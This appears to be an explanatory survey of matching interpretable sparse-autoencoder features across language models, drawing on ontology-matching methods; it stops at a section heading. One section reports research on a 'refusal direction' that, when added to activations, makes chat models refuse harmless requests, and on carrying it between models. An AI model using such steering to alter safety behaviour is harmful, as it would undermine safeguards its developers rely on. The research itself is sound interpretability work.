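# Matching interpretable features across AI models with methods from ontology alignment

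## Features, ontologies and the matching problem

Feature matching across AI models is the task of finding which learned units in one neural network correspond to which units in another. A language model computes with long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers do, and their tools break the lists into thousands or even millions of units, many of which seem to stand for something a person could name, such as French text or railway stations. The tools usually run on one model at a time, so two models yield two separate inventories of units with no links between their entries.

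Computer scientists have faced a similar problem before. Museums, retailers and biomedical databases each have their own ontology, a formal inventory of concepts, and eventually someone has to join two of them. The field of ontology matching develops programs to do this. It has held common tests since 2004, as Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues recount in *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025*.

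The most immediate use of a reliable match between models would be to reuse one model's feature descriptions for another. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, point out that researchers currently train a new decomposition for every model and describe its units from scratch, and that one public suite of decompositions contains millions of units that need descriptions. With a reliable match, developers could also compare two versions of a model to see what a round of training had added or removed. Other findings might also transfer between models. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) between the activations of small and large language models, and used them to transfer a decomposition from one size of model to another, which saved computation.

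### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons, each a single number in the list, are a poor unit for comparing models. Neurons in large language models rarely respond to just one property, and many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes an explanation. In this account, a model represents each feature, such as a property of the input, as a direction in the space of its activations, and adds up the directions of the features that are present. A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, so a model with more than m features has to let some directions overlap. Reading off one feature then also picks up a little of the others. This is called superposition. It is useful when features are sparse, because features that are rarely present seldom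 interfere with each other.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which one neuron stores two features as h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is 0 or 1. A positive h means the first feature is present, a negative h means the second is, and zero means neither is. This reading fails only when both are present, since 1 − 1 is also zero. If each feature independently appears in 1% of inputs, both appear in 1 input in 10,000. The neuron therefore encodes both features with few errors, even though it doesn't stand for any single property.

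Neurons have another defect, which has nothing to do with crowding. Take two features on two perpendicular neuron axes and rotate the whole arrangement by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, though no information has gone missing. In some parts of a network the choice of axes is pure convention. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could multiply a model's word embeddings by any invertible matrix M, multiply the weights that follow by its inverse, and have a model that behaves identically with completely different neurons. The same freedom exists in a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output and a common place to look for features. (Layers that apply a nonlinear function to each number separately do give their axes a special status, but even there features often fail to line up with them.)

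A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the directions themselves. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a very large stock. In the notation of Shi and colleagues, it has two steps:

Encoder: z = σ(Uh + b)

Decoder: ĥ = Dz + c

Here h is the model's activation. The matrix U and the offsets b turn it into one score for each item in the stock, and σ is typically a function that sets negative scores to zero (a ReLU). The result z is a long list of mostly zeros. Each column of D is a decoder direction, the vector that one item adds to the reconstruction ĥ, scaled by its entry in z; c is a constant. Training uses no labels and pushes ĥ towards h while penalising or capping the number of items in use.

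In a small example, the activation h has two numbers and the SAE has three items, with decoder directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. The rows of U equal those directions, and both offsets are zero. For h = (2, 0), the scores are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU leaves z = (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (2, 0), a perfect reconstruction. The other two directions work equally well alone, so three features fit into two dimensions. If the first feature is present at strength 2 and the second at strength 1, then h = (1.5, 0.87). The scores are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the SAE reconstructs (1.5, 0) and misses the second feature entirely.

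That miss is a good reason to distinguish latents from features. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) uses *latent* for the learned component, with its activation and its decoder direction, and *feature* for the property that the component may capture. A latent can capture a feature well, partly or not at all. The full set of latents is called a dictionary. One dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million are live, as Shi and colleagues note. Neither figure is a count of the model's features.

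### Why two dictionaries do not line up

Latent 512 in one dictionary has no particular relation to latent 512 in another. The numbering is arbitrary, because reordering the rows of U, the entries of b and the columns of D in the same way doesn't change what the SAE computes.

The angle between two decoder directions is meaningful only if both directions lie in the same space. If model A's activations have 2,000 numbers and model B's have 4,000, the angle is undefined. If both have 2,000, the angle can be computed but means nothing, because each model's axes are arbitrary, by the same argument from M and its inverse. Suvorikova and colleagues compare decoder directions only between SAEs trained at the same location in the same model, where the directions share a space.

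Two models can be compared on the same text, but their tokens have to be aligned first. Each model uses its own tokenizer to split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the twelfth token in A may belong to a different word from the twelfth token in B. Ognev and colleagues step through the token sequences in parallel and close a window whenever all of them decode to the same stretch of text. They then read each model's activation at the last token of the window. The scale of activations also differs between models. They report that post-hoc matching, which pairs the latents of separately trained dictionaries by how closely their activations correlate, finds partners for only a minority of latents.

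### What ontology matching compares

Shvaiko and Euzenat's *Ontology Matching* says that an ontology typically provides a vocabulary for a domain and specifies what the terms mean. *KROMA* (2025) gives a more minimal definition, a finite set of concept names and a set of relations between them. Most ontologies contain more than this, such as properties and instances. In Shvaiko and Euzenat's example, one online retailer buys another and has to combine their catalogues. The first catalogue has a class Book, which is a kind of Product and has properties such as price. The catalogue's listed instances include Albert Camus's *La chute*. The second catalogue has a class Monograph.

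The link between Book and Monograph is a correspondence. In *Relaxed Precision and Recall for Ontology Matching*, Ehrig and Euzenat (2005) write it as four items, ⟨e, e′, r, n⟩: an entity from each ontology, a relation r between them, and a confidence n from 0 to 1. For the retailers, the relation is "more general than", since every monograph is a book but some books are not monographs. Other relations include equivalence and "less general than". The confidence is the vaguest of the four items. Ehrig and Euzenat complained that no matching method at the time gave it an explicit meaning.

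A set of correspondences between two ontologies is an alignment. (The word has no connection here with aligning AI to human intentions.) An alignment may pair entities one to one, or link one entity to several. A program that takes two ontologies and returns an alignment is a matcher, and to score it evaluators need a reference alignment R, a set of correspondences that they treat as correct. If the matcher returns A, then:

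Precision = |A ∩ R| / |A|

Recall = |A ∩ R| / |R|

Precision is the share of the returned correspondences that are right, recall the share of the right ones that the matcher found. Ehrig and Euzenat illustrate this with two small ontologies about cars:

| Reference alignment R | Matcher's alignment A |
|---|---|
| Object = Thing | Vehicle = Thing |
| Car = Automobile | Car = Porsche |
| Speed = Characteristic | hasSpeed = hasProperty |
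| 250kmh = fast | 250kmh = fast |
| PorscheKA123 = MarcsPorsche | MotorKA1 = MarcsPorsche |

Only "250kmh = fast" appears in both alignments, so precision and recall are both 1/5, or 0.2. If the matcher had returned only four correspondences, including this one, precision would be 0.25 and recall would stay at 0.2. Near misses count as errors in both measures. Car = Porsche is an understandable mistake, but Ehrig and Euzenat also construct a plainly silly alignment, which includes Boat = Porsche and Marc = fast, and its precision and recall are also 0.2.

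The reference alignment can contain mistakes. Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, treat it as a guide that may be imperfect but can be used to compare systems. They also use the usual single score, F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

### The analogy and where it fails

*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) lists four kinds of evidence that a curated ontology provides to matchers: the labels of entities, the structure of the hierarchy, the instances in each class, and the axioms, which are logical statements that a reasoning program can use. Dictionaries of latents have rough counterparts to most of these.

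| In an ontology | Nearest counterpart in a dictionary | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Latent | An editor chose the concept; training produced the latent |
| Instance of a concept | Token position where the latent fires | Firing comes in degrees, so membership needs a cut-off |
| Label | Automatic description | Someone, or some program, guesses it afterwards from examples |
| Hierarchy ("is a kind of") | Relations among latents, such as firing together | Researchers have to infer them, and they have exceptions |
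| Axiom | None | No logical check on a proposed match |

The analogy in the table is largely untested. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run a standard ontology matcher on the dictionaries of two models. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) do the reverse in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, using a single model's SAE to match ontologies. A matcher's record on anatomy or conference ontologies is therefore a reason to try its methods on latents, but not yet evidence that they would work there.

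The comparison is probably weakest for labels. A class is named by someone who knew what it was for. A latent is described by someone who looks at the inputs on which it fires most strongly and guesses what they have in common, and people find such patterns too easily. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an early language model. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top-activating sentences for real coordinates of the model's activations, in 82% of the sets for random directions, and in 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the direction described.

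The hierarchy row has a subtler fault. In an ontology, an instance of a narrow class is by definition an instance of the broader class. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to latents, so that a general latent should fire whenever a more specific one does. Absorption breaks this rule. One active latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two, so training can fold the general latent's contribution into the specific latent's decoder direction, and the general latent then does not fire. In the Gemma-2-2B language model, for instance, a latent for words beginning with S does not fire on "short" because a latent specific to that word fires instead. Grandien and colleagues tested SAEs trained on visual data and found that absorption systematically damaged the hierarchies.

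Some ontology matchers use axioms to catch errors, rejecting sets of correspondences that lead to a contradiction. Latents have no axioms, so this check is unavailable, and they have no author's definitions to consult. The set of latents is also less settled than the set of entities in an ontology, because a new training run on the same model can produce somewhat different latents.

### A running example: stations

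Suppose model A's dictionary has one latent that fires on mentions of stations. Model B's dictionary has no such latent; it has one for railway stations and another for metro stations. Out of 100 mentions of stations in some shared text, 60 are of railway stations and 40 of metro stations, and every latent fires exactly where it should. (Real latents are never this tidy.)

The correct alignment has two correspondences, each stating that A's station latent is more general than one of B's latents, not equivalent to it. A matcher restricted to one-to-one pairs has to drop one of them, and a matcher that returns "station = railway station" scores zero against this reference, even though its answer is close. If B's railway latent alone stands in for A's station latent, it has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.6 and an F-score of 0.75. Using both of B's latents raises the F-score to 1. *Evaluating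 the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) addresses the same problem in matching latents to human-annotated concepts by letting a group of latents match a single concept.

It is less clear why the two inventories differ. B may represent a distinction that A ignores, or both models may represent it and B's dictionary may just be larger. Wider dictionaries often replace one latent with several narrower ones, which is called splitting and can happen without any finer structure in the data. Shi and colleagues describe a demonstration by Makelov and colleagues, who took data with exactly two underlying features and found that a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents did better on the combined measure of reconstruction and sparsity than the best possible dictionary of two. So even a fully correct alignment for the stations might not show whether the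 models differ or only their dictionaries do. Training a wider SAE on model A would be one way to find out.

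## What it can mean for two features to be the same

Suppose a researcher trains two SAEs on the same layer of one model and finds a latent for stations in each. The two latents might add the same vector to the reconstruction, fire on the same words, or have the same effect on what the model writes next. Suvorikova and colleagues define a measure for each kind of similarity and work out how much the measures can differ.

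The two latents have activations z₁ and z₂ on each input, and decoder directions d₁ and d₂, each scaled to length 1. F is the rest of the model, from the SAE's layer to the logits, which are the scores the model gives to every possible next token. E[·] is an average over inputs.

Direction: s_dir = d₁ · d₂

Co-activation: ρ = E[z₁z₂] / √(E[z₁²] E[z₂²])

Output effect: s_out = E[e₁ · e₂] / √(E[‖e₁‖²] E[‖e₂‖²]), where e₁ = F(h − z₁d₁) − F(h)

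In the third formula, e₁ is the change in the logits when someone subtracts latent 1's contribution from the activation h and runs the rest of the model as usual.

All three are cosines. Co-activation is the cosine between two latents' lists of activations, with one entry per input, and it runs from 0 to 1 because activations are never negative. Unlike a correlation, it does not subtract the averages first, so latents that fire often can score well above 0 even when they are unrelated. Two unrelated latents that each fire at strength 1 on half of all tokens score 0.5, but they score only 0.01 if each fires on 1% of tokens, so the effect is small for most sparse latents.

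### Same direction, different inputs

Direction and co-activation do not constrain each other. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that a pair of latents can have a direction cosine of 1 and a co-activation of 0, or a cosine of 0 and a co-activation of 1. Both cases can occur in two dimensions, even when the SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly.

For the first, let the model's activation be h = (s, 0), where s is 1 on half of the inputs and 3 on the other half. An SAE can use two latents with the same direction (1, 0):

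z₁ = ReLU(1.5 − 0.5s)

z₂ = ReLU(1.5s − 1.5)

When s = 1, the activations are 1 and 0, and when s = 3, they are 0 and 3. The reconstruction is exact in both cases. If two training runs reach this solution, the "weak" latent from one run and the "strong" latent from the other have identical directions and never fire together. Splitting could produce the same pattern. For example, a railway latent and a metro latent might both write along what was a single station direction in a smaller dictionary.

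At the other extreme, suppose h = (s, s), with one latent along (1, 0) and one along (0, 1). Both fire at strength s on every input, so their co-activation is 1, but their directions are perpendicular. This could happen when two properties always occur together.

These constructed cases show that a high score on one measure guarantees nothing about the other, but they don't show how often trained dictionaries come near either extreme.

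### What happens when a latent is removed

The output measure is easiest to analyse if F is linear apart from a constant. Then a single matrix J, the Jacobian, gives the change in each logit per unit change in each coordinate of h. Removing latent 1 changes the output by exactly −z₁Jd₁. Putting this into the formula for s_out gives a product:

s_out = ρ × cos(Jd₁, Jd₂)

A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the output similarity s_out can't exceed the co-activation ρ in magnitude. If ρ is 0.3, then s_out is between −0.3 and 0.3, whatever the two directions are.

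The second factor compares directions after J has transformed them, so it can differ greatly from the plain cosine. If the output is the sum of h's two coordinates, the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have exactly the same effect. If the output instead depends only on the second coordinate, the directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have opposite effects and s_out = −ρ, even though their cosine is 0.98. A researcher who matched latents by direction alone would pair latents with these two directions despite their opposite effects.

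Real models are not linear, so J varies from input to input and the bound can fail. Suppose two latents each fire at strength 1 on ten inputs but have only one of those inputs in common, so ρ is 0.1. If the output responds to these latents only on the shared input, and in the same way to both, then s_out is 1. Suvorikova and colleagues repair the bound by weighting each input by the output's sensitivity there, but the repaired bound no longer follows from co-activation alone.

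Second, J describes only the effects of small steps, and removing a latent altogether isn't a small step. For the function F(x) = x + 5x³ at x = 0, the slope predicts that a step of −1 will change the output by −1, but the true change is −6. The curvature at x = 0 is zero, so checking it there would not reveal the error. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore need a limit on the curvature along the whole path from the original activation to the altered one, which they use to bound the part of each effect that the linear estimate could miss. If that part is at most a fraction r of the true effect for both latents, the linear and exact similarities differ by at most 4r. This allows a difference of 0.4 at r = 0.1. At r = 0.5 the bound is 2, which is uninformative because two cosines can never differ by more than that. The activation enters the calculation as its fourth power, so inputs with strong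 activations count heavily.

Two latents that never fire together have an output similarity of zero in any model, because removing a latent changes nothing on inputs where it does not fire. This part of the result does not depend on linearity, and it applies to the weak and strong latents above even though they write along the same direction.

### From one model to two

When the features come from two models, the direction measure fails first, because each model's axes are arbitrary. Swapping two axes throughout model B and adjusting its weights to match could reduce a cosine from 1 to 0 without changing what B computes.

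Murphy and Brostow (2026) qualify this kind of argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. The language models they study rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer uses it. In such a model, later weights can fully undo a change of axes only if it is a rotation or reflection, with at most a uniform change of scale. Angles between two directions inside one model are therefore well defined, but the orientation of A's space relative to B's is still arbitrary.

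Comparing directions across models requires a map between their activation spaces, for example h_B ≈ Ph_A + b. A decoder direction d from A then becomes Pd in B. The constant b drops out because a direction is a difference between two activations. The cosine between Pd and a decoder direction in B is well defined, but it depends on the map as much as on the latents.

The rule for moving a direction also depends on its use. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) distinguishes a steering direction, which someone adds to the activation, from a probe, which turns the activation into a score. Moving a steering direction from A to B means applying P, while moving a probe means applying the transpose of a second map, fitted from B to A. An SAE latent combines the two, since its encoder row reads the activation as a probe does and its decoder direction adds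 to it as a steering direction does. Chen and colleagues therefore fit maps in both directions together, with a penalty when mapping an activation to the other model and back doesn't recover it. To apply A's SAE to B, they map B's activation into A's space, run the SAE there and map the reconstruction back. Because both maps are affine, they can be folded into the SAE's encoder and decoder, which gives a new SAE on B with a transferred copy of every latent.

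The copies are imperfect. The share of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained rises from 0.21 in Gemma-2-2B to 0.42 after transfer to Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.11 to 0.39 between two sizes of GPT-2. This is partly because the transferred SAE's outputs are limited to a subspace with no more dimensions than the small model's space.

Co-activation can be measured across two models without a map between them. It uses one number per latent per input, so it needs only shared text and aligned tokens, and changing the scale or axes of either model doesn't affect it. In the station example, if every latent fires at strength 1, A's station latent has a co-activation of 60/√(100 × 60), or 0.77, with B's railway latent and 0.63 with B's metro latent. Both values are below 1 even though every latent fires exactly where it should.

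For output effects, the two models need a common output. Their logits are lists over different vocabularies, so the product e₁ · e₂ is undefined until someone selects entries that correspond. Murphy and Brostow keep only words that are a single token in all the tokenizers they use, which leaves 13,369 of the 40,000 most frequent English words. A cruder choice is a behaviour that exists in both models, such as the share of prompts that the model refuses. Once the outputs are comparable, the product formula goes through with each model's own Jacobian, and under the same linear assumption co-activation still limits output similarity. (Suvorikova and colleagues prove only the single-model case, but the algebra is identical.)

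### Testing a match by intervening

The most direct test of a proposed match is to intervene on both latents and compare the results. In each model, the experimenter either removes the latent's contribution (ablation) or adds a multiple of its decoder direction to the activations (steering). The multiple has to be scaled to the latent's usual strength, because activation scales differ between models. Mismatched latents and random directions of the same length serve as controls.

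Ablation acts only where the latent fires, whereas steering can act on any text. The weak and strong latents from the earlier example would therefore steer a model identically, though their ablation effects never coincide.

Ognev and colleagues ran the steering version on four small language models with different tokenizers, using a single dictionary trained for all four. They took 280 latents, most selected partly because their activations already correlated well across models. For each latent, they added four times its typical strong activation in each model and listed the 30 tokens whose logits rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with 0.00 for mismatched latents. This understates the agreement because they compared the tokens as strings: a latent for geological strata promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma-3 and the Chinese equivalents in Qwen3. Some latents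 failed, such as those for word fragments, which promoted incoherent sets of tokens in every model.

They then steered with 12 of the latents while the models wrote short continuations. Language models that were not told the condition judged the text. At the latent's natural strength, the intended concept appeared 16 to 22 percentage points more often, with little loss of coherence. At twice that strength, the gain was 30 to 42 points, but the text became visibly worse. Random controls stayed within 4 points of the baseline. Latents for broad topics usually worked. Latents that detect particular tokens, such as month names or citation years, did not work at any strength. Steering can't show whether two such latents are the same, because neither has a visible effect.

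### Carrying a direction from one model to another

A more common design starts with a direction in A, carries it into B through a fitted map, and compares its effect with that of a direction found in B. Most of this work uses steering vectors or probes, which researchers build from labelled examples, rather than SAE latents. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested a refusal direction on 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions, and adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests. Sadeghi and Becker carried truthfulness and sentiment directions between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model.

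| Direction carried into B | Text used to fit the map | Share of B's own result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, steering | 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | Armstrong and colleagues |
| Refusal, steering | The same, plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts | 102% | Armstrong and colleagues |
| Refusal, steering | School maths problems only | 2% | Armstrong and colleagues |
| Truthfulness and sentiment, steering | Neutral sentences | 44–93% | Sadeghi and Becker |
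| Truthfulness and sentiment, probe | Neutral sentences | 81–91% of above-chance performance | Sadeghi and Becker |

The refusal results depend heavily on the text used to fit the map. Armstrong and colleagues explain this by coverage. They fit the map by ridge regression, which shrinks it along axes where the training data barely vary. If the total squared variation along an axis is v and the regression's penalty is λ, the map preserves a fraction v/(v + λ) of a vector's component along that axis. With λ = 10, this fraction is 91% when v = 100 and 9% when v = 1. Maths problems presumably vary little along whatever separates harmful requests from harmless ones. A score based on this idea tracked transfer success across more than 16,000 runs.

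Coverage may also explain why some languages transferred better than others in Chen and colleagues' experiment on Gemma-2. They steered the model with 9 billion parameters towards answering in other languages, using either its own vectors or vectors transferred from the model with 2 billion. For German, its own vector produced German in 85% of responses and the transferred vector in 83%. For Czech, the figures were 55% and 0%. Languages that are frequent in web text, the kind of text on which they had fitted the map, tended to transfer better. For French, the model's own vector worked in only 9% of responses and the transferred one in 69%, which shows that measuring transfer as a share of the receiving model's own result means little when that model's own vector is poor.

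*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) criticises most earlier work on transferring steering vectors for measuring coarse outcomes, such as the refusal rate or the language of a response. Murphy and Brostow also measured side effects. Each of their vectors promotes one word, and they compared how the vectors changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words. For example, a vector that promotes "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". Across 56 pairings of models from different families, they fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. The side effects of the transferred vector and of the receiving model's own vector had a rank correlation of 0.78 at middle layers and 0.72 at late ones. An unrestricted linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78, and a map fitted on shuffled words scored no higher than zero.

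However, this compares two vectors inside one receiving model. When each model received its own vector for the same word, the agreement between the side effects in the two models was only about 0.45. The lower number is probably more relevant to whether two models share a feature.

### The same feature or only a good map

Experiments on image classifiers give some reason to distrust transfer. In model stitching, a small trained layer connects the first part of one network to the last part of another. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, stitched a late layer of one network into a much earlier layer of another with high accuracy. They suspected that the stitch was producing different representations that happened to give similar results. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched in models trained on entirely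 different tasks and kinds of data, and even clustered random noise, which has no features in common with a classifier.

How the experimenter trains the map affects what counts as a match. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) contrasts training on the receiving network's task error with matching its activations directly. Under the first method, any activation that leads to the right answer is acceptable. Chen and colleagues, Armstrong and colleagues, and Sadeghi and Becker all match activations, which is stricter.

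It doesn't remove the worry about clusters, though. Suppose A's refusal direction responds to violent vocabulary and B's to the intent behind a request. Both properties separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, so a map fitted on 16 prompts of each kind can send one direction to the other, and the transfer will work even though the features differ. The 102% is therefore weaker evidence of a shared feature than it looks. The 54% from ordinary questions is arguably better evidence, as are Murphy and Brostow's results on words they left out of the fitting.

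Controls also help test whether steering in almost any direction might have changed the behaviour. In Armstrong and colleagues' tests, random directions passed through the same kind of map recovered at most 1% of the refusal steering effect. But they also describe an earlier study by Syed in which random directions changed behaviour about as much as the transferred direction did.

Successful steering doesn't show that a map between two models is accurate overall, because one direction can survive a map that loses most of the other information in the activations. *VERS* (2026) used a direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to successfully steer larger Qwen3 models of every size tested, up to 235 billion. But when the small model's tools described and rebuilt two larger models' activations through fitted maps, they recovered only 33 to 39% of the variance, compared with 63%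 in the small model itself.

A direction can also transfer between models whose dictionaries have no matching latents for it. If A's station direction makes B write about stations when carried into B, then some direction in B's space has that effect. But B's dictionary may contain only a railway latent and a metro latent, and B may never use the carried direction in its own computation. Sadeghi and Becker similarly note that transfer tests what a direction does in the target, and that the two representations need not be identical.

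*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a variant that uses paired latents in place of the map. The latents come from a shared dictionary, in which each has one decoder direction in A and another in B. To translate a steering vector, the method selects the latents whose A directions have the highest cosine similarity to the vector, then averages their B directions, weighted by those similarities. The same method could test any proposed list of matches, with a shuffled list as the control.

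## Matching features by their activations on the same text

The usual way to match latents from separately trained dictionaries is to run both models on the same text and look for latents that fire in the same places. At each aligned position, the experimenter records the activation aᵢ of every latent in A's dictionary and the activation bⱼ of every latent in B's. The next step is to compute the Pearson correlation for every pair:

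rᵢⱼ = E[(aᵢ − μᵢ)(bⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢσⱼ)

E is an average over positions, and μ and σ are each latent's mean and standard deviation. rᵢⱼ is the co-activation measure ρ with the means subtracted. Latent i's partner is the latent j with the highest rᵢⱼ.

Two dictionaries of 16,384 latents each have about 268 million possible pairs. Storing their correlations at four bytes each takes about 1 GB. Running totals of the activations, their squares and their products are enough to compute the correlations, so the activations themselves don't have to be stored. Over a million tokens, multiplying every pair at every position would take 268 trillion multiplications. But if only 100 latents fire at a time in each dictionary, only 10,000 of the products at each position are nonzero, so 10 billion multiplications are enough.

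The result depends on which dictionary the matching starts from. In the station example, A's station latent correlates more strongly with B's railway latent than with B's metro latent. Matching from A to B therefore pairs the station latent with the railway latent and leaves out the metro latent, while matching from B to A pairs both the railway and metro latents with the station latent. The procedure also returns a partner for every latent, including those with no counterpart, so a correlation means little without a baseline.

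The method is older than SAEs. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) traces it to 2015 work on "convergent learning" by Li, Yosinski and colleagues, who correlated individual neurons across networks with the same architecture. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied it to SAE latents from two one-layer language models. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues correlated neurons across GPT-2 models and found some "universal" neurons that recur across training runs.

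### Lining up the tokens

Wang and colleagues and Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*) compared models that share a tokenizer. Models with different tokenizers need the matching text windows introduced earlier. This method of matching windows comes from *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, and Ognev and colleagues extended it from two models to any number.

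Each model's window starts with one token. If the texts in the two windows differ, the program adds a token to whichever window holds less text and compares again. Suppose A's tokenizer has a single token for "1989" and B's splits it into "198" and "9". The texts differ at first, so the program adds "9" to B's window, and they then match. The program pairs A's activation at "1989" with B's activation at "9".

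This alignment rarely fails on ordinary English. With four tokenizers and 4 million windows, Ognev and colleagues found that 93% of windows closed immediately, with one token from each model. Only 9 of 11,504 chunks of text failed to align to the end. Seven of these were in Khmer, Hebrew or Lao, where some tokenizers split a single character into several pieces. The other two were long strings of digits that exceeded the limit of 16 tokens per window. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports failures in 0.8 to 0.9% of 1,000 samples, mostly chats with emoji, unusual quotation marks or other special characters. After a failure, both programs discard the rest of that piece of text. The loss is small, but it probably affects mostly latents for emoji or non-Latin scripts, which may already be rare.

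Taking only the last token of each window is a bigger compromise. It relies on the model's attention to carry the meaning of the whole window to that token. If a latent in B fires on "198" but not on the final "9", the comparison counts it as inactive. Taking each latent's highest activation within the window might avoid this.

### How closely the best partners agree

Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention and instead passes information along the text in a running state. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents after every block of both models, 12 in Pythia and 24 in Mamba. For each Pythia latent, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the best partner on 1 million tokens. They also ran comparisons in which less had changed:

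| Pythia's latents compared with | Mean correlation with best partner |
|---|---|
| A second SAE on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| A Pythia model trained from another random seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| A random SAE with the same size and sparsity | Below 0.2 |

The random baseline is needed because the maximum of several hundred thousand correlations will be well above zero by chance. Training a new SAE on the same model (top row) already brings the mean down to 0.806. Retraining the model lowers it by another 0.08, and changing the architecture by only about 0.04 more, so most of the shortfall from 1 is not due to architecture. Partners also tend to be at the same relative depth. For example, a latent in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers usually has its partner around layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

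Correlations varied widely around the mean. More than a quarter of Pythia's latents had a partner with a correlation above 0.95, but correlations close to 1 mostly belonged to latents for single tokens, such as a prefix or a punctuation mark. Latents that GPT-4o rated as simpler tended to have more strongly correlated partners. Latents for broader themes mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Two such latents can respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples of it, which lowers their Pearson correlation but not a measure that compares only the sets of positions where they fire. Below about 0.2, most latents had no clear interpretation. Wang and colleagues could not identify any latent as specific to one architecture, because a low score might mean that the feature was missing from the other model or just that it was complex.

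The mean also depends on the SAEs. It fell from 0.681 to 0.643 with an SAE design that keeps a fixed number of latents active, and it rose to 0.792 with models of 2.8 billion parameters. Ognev and colleagues, who matched single layers of models with different tokenizers, report a median of 0.45 across models and 0.77 between two SAEs on one model. Comparing such figures between studies is therefore risky, and comparing a figure with a ceiling from the same study is more informative.

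Individual neurons did much worse, with a mean best correlation of 0.291 between Pythia and Mamba. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, explain how superposition can lower the correlations between neurons even when two models represent exactly the same features. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If a neuron in model A responds to f₁ alone and a neuron in model B responds to (f₁ + f₂ + f₃)/√3, their correlation is 1/√3, or 0.58. With n features mixed equally, it is 1/√n. If both neurons mix two features equally and have one in common, the correlation is 0.5.

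They also prove that the loss can be recovered in principle. The two sets of recovered features match with a correlation of 1 if the features are sparse enough, the mixtures keep different combinations of features far enough apart, and the method recovers the features exactly. They then tested SAEs, which don't recover features exactly, on small networks that had to store 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Two networks trained from different seeds arranged the features differently. Comparing SAE latents instead of neurons raised the matching score sharply at 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it at 8, perhaps because the two 8-neuron networks had stored largely different features. They found similar gains in the deeper layers of image classifiers.

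The same arithmetic applies when B's dictionary splits one of A's latents into several. If the n parts are equally common and never fire together, A's latent has a correlation of about 1/√n with each part. For two parts this is 0.71, close to the mean for Pythia and Mamba. So a correlation of 0.7 may come from two latents that respond to slightly different things, or from one latent in A that corresponds perfectly to two in B taken together.

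### Testing for independence

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) tested whether the latents of different models are statistically independent. They ran 24 language, text-embedding and image models on captioned photographs. For language models, they averaged the activations over each caption so that differences between tokenizers did not matter. They trained an SAE for each kind of representation and removed latents that fired on more than 10% or less than 0.001% of the items.

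For two models, let Z₁ and Z₂ be the tables of activations, with one row per item and one column per latent. Their score is the cosine between the whole tables after reordering the columns of Z₂ in the best possible way:

corr(Z₁, Z₂) = max over Π of ⟨Z₁, Z₂Π⟩ / (‖Z₁‖ ‖Z₂‖)

Here Π reorders the columns, which matches the latents one to one. For the baseline, they shuffled the rows of one table, pairing each caption or photograph in one model with a random one in the other, and found the best reordering again. The real scores were thousands of standard deviations higher than the shuffled ones.

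This rules out independence, but even a few shared latents, such as ones for people or animals, could be enough to do that. The number of standard deviations also depends more on how little the shuffled scores vary than on how many latents match. More usefully, Bangachev and colleagues found that an item's ten nearest neighbours usually agreed better between models when computed from SAE activations instead of the original embeddings, especially between text and image models. This fits Longon and colleagues' account.

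### Whether matched latents are arranged alike

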